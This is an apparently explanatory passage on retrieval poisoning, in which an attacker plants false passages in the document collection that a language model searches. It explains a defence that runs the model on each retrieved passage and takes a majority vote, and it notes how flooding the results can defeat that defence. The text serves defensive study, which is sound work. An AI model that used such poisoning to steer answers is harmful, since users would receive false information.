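Many systems look up documents when a user asks a question and give them to the language model along with the question. An attacker can plant false passages in the document collection without touching any training data. A vote can limit the damage in much the same way as for backdoors, although this attack is not a backdoor in the sense used so far.

The defender runs the model on each retrieved passage separately and takes a vote on the answers. If eight of ten passages support one answer and two support another, replacing two passages cannot change the result, but replacing three could produce a tie. The system needs ten short runs of one model and no extra training, so it takes far less compute than an ensemble of hundreds of models.

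The budget, however, counts passages among the ten results, and an attacker who plants 250 passages on a topic might fill all ten places. The defender therefore has to limit how many results can come from one source and know that the sources are independent. The method works best for questions with short factual answers, because a model that sees only one passage at a time may fail, even without an attack, when the answer requires combining several.
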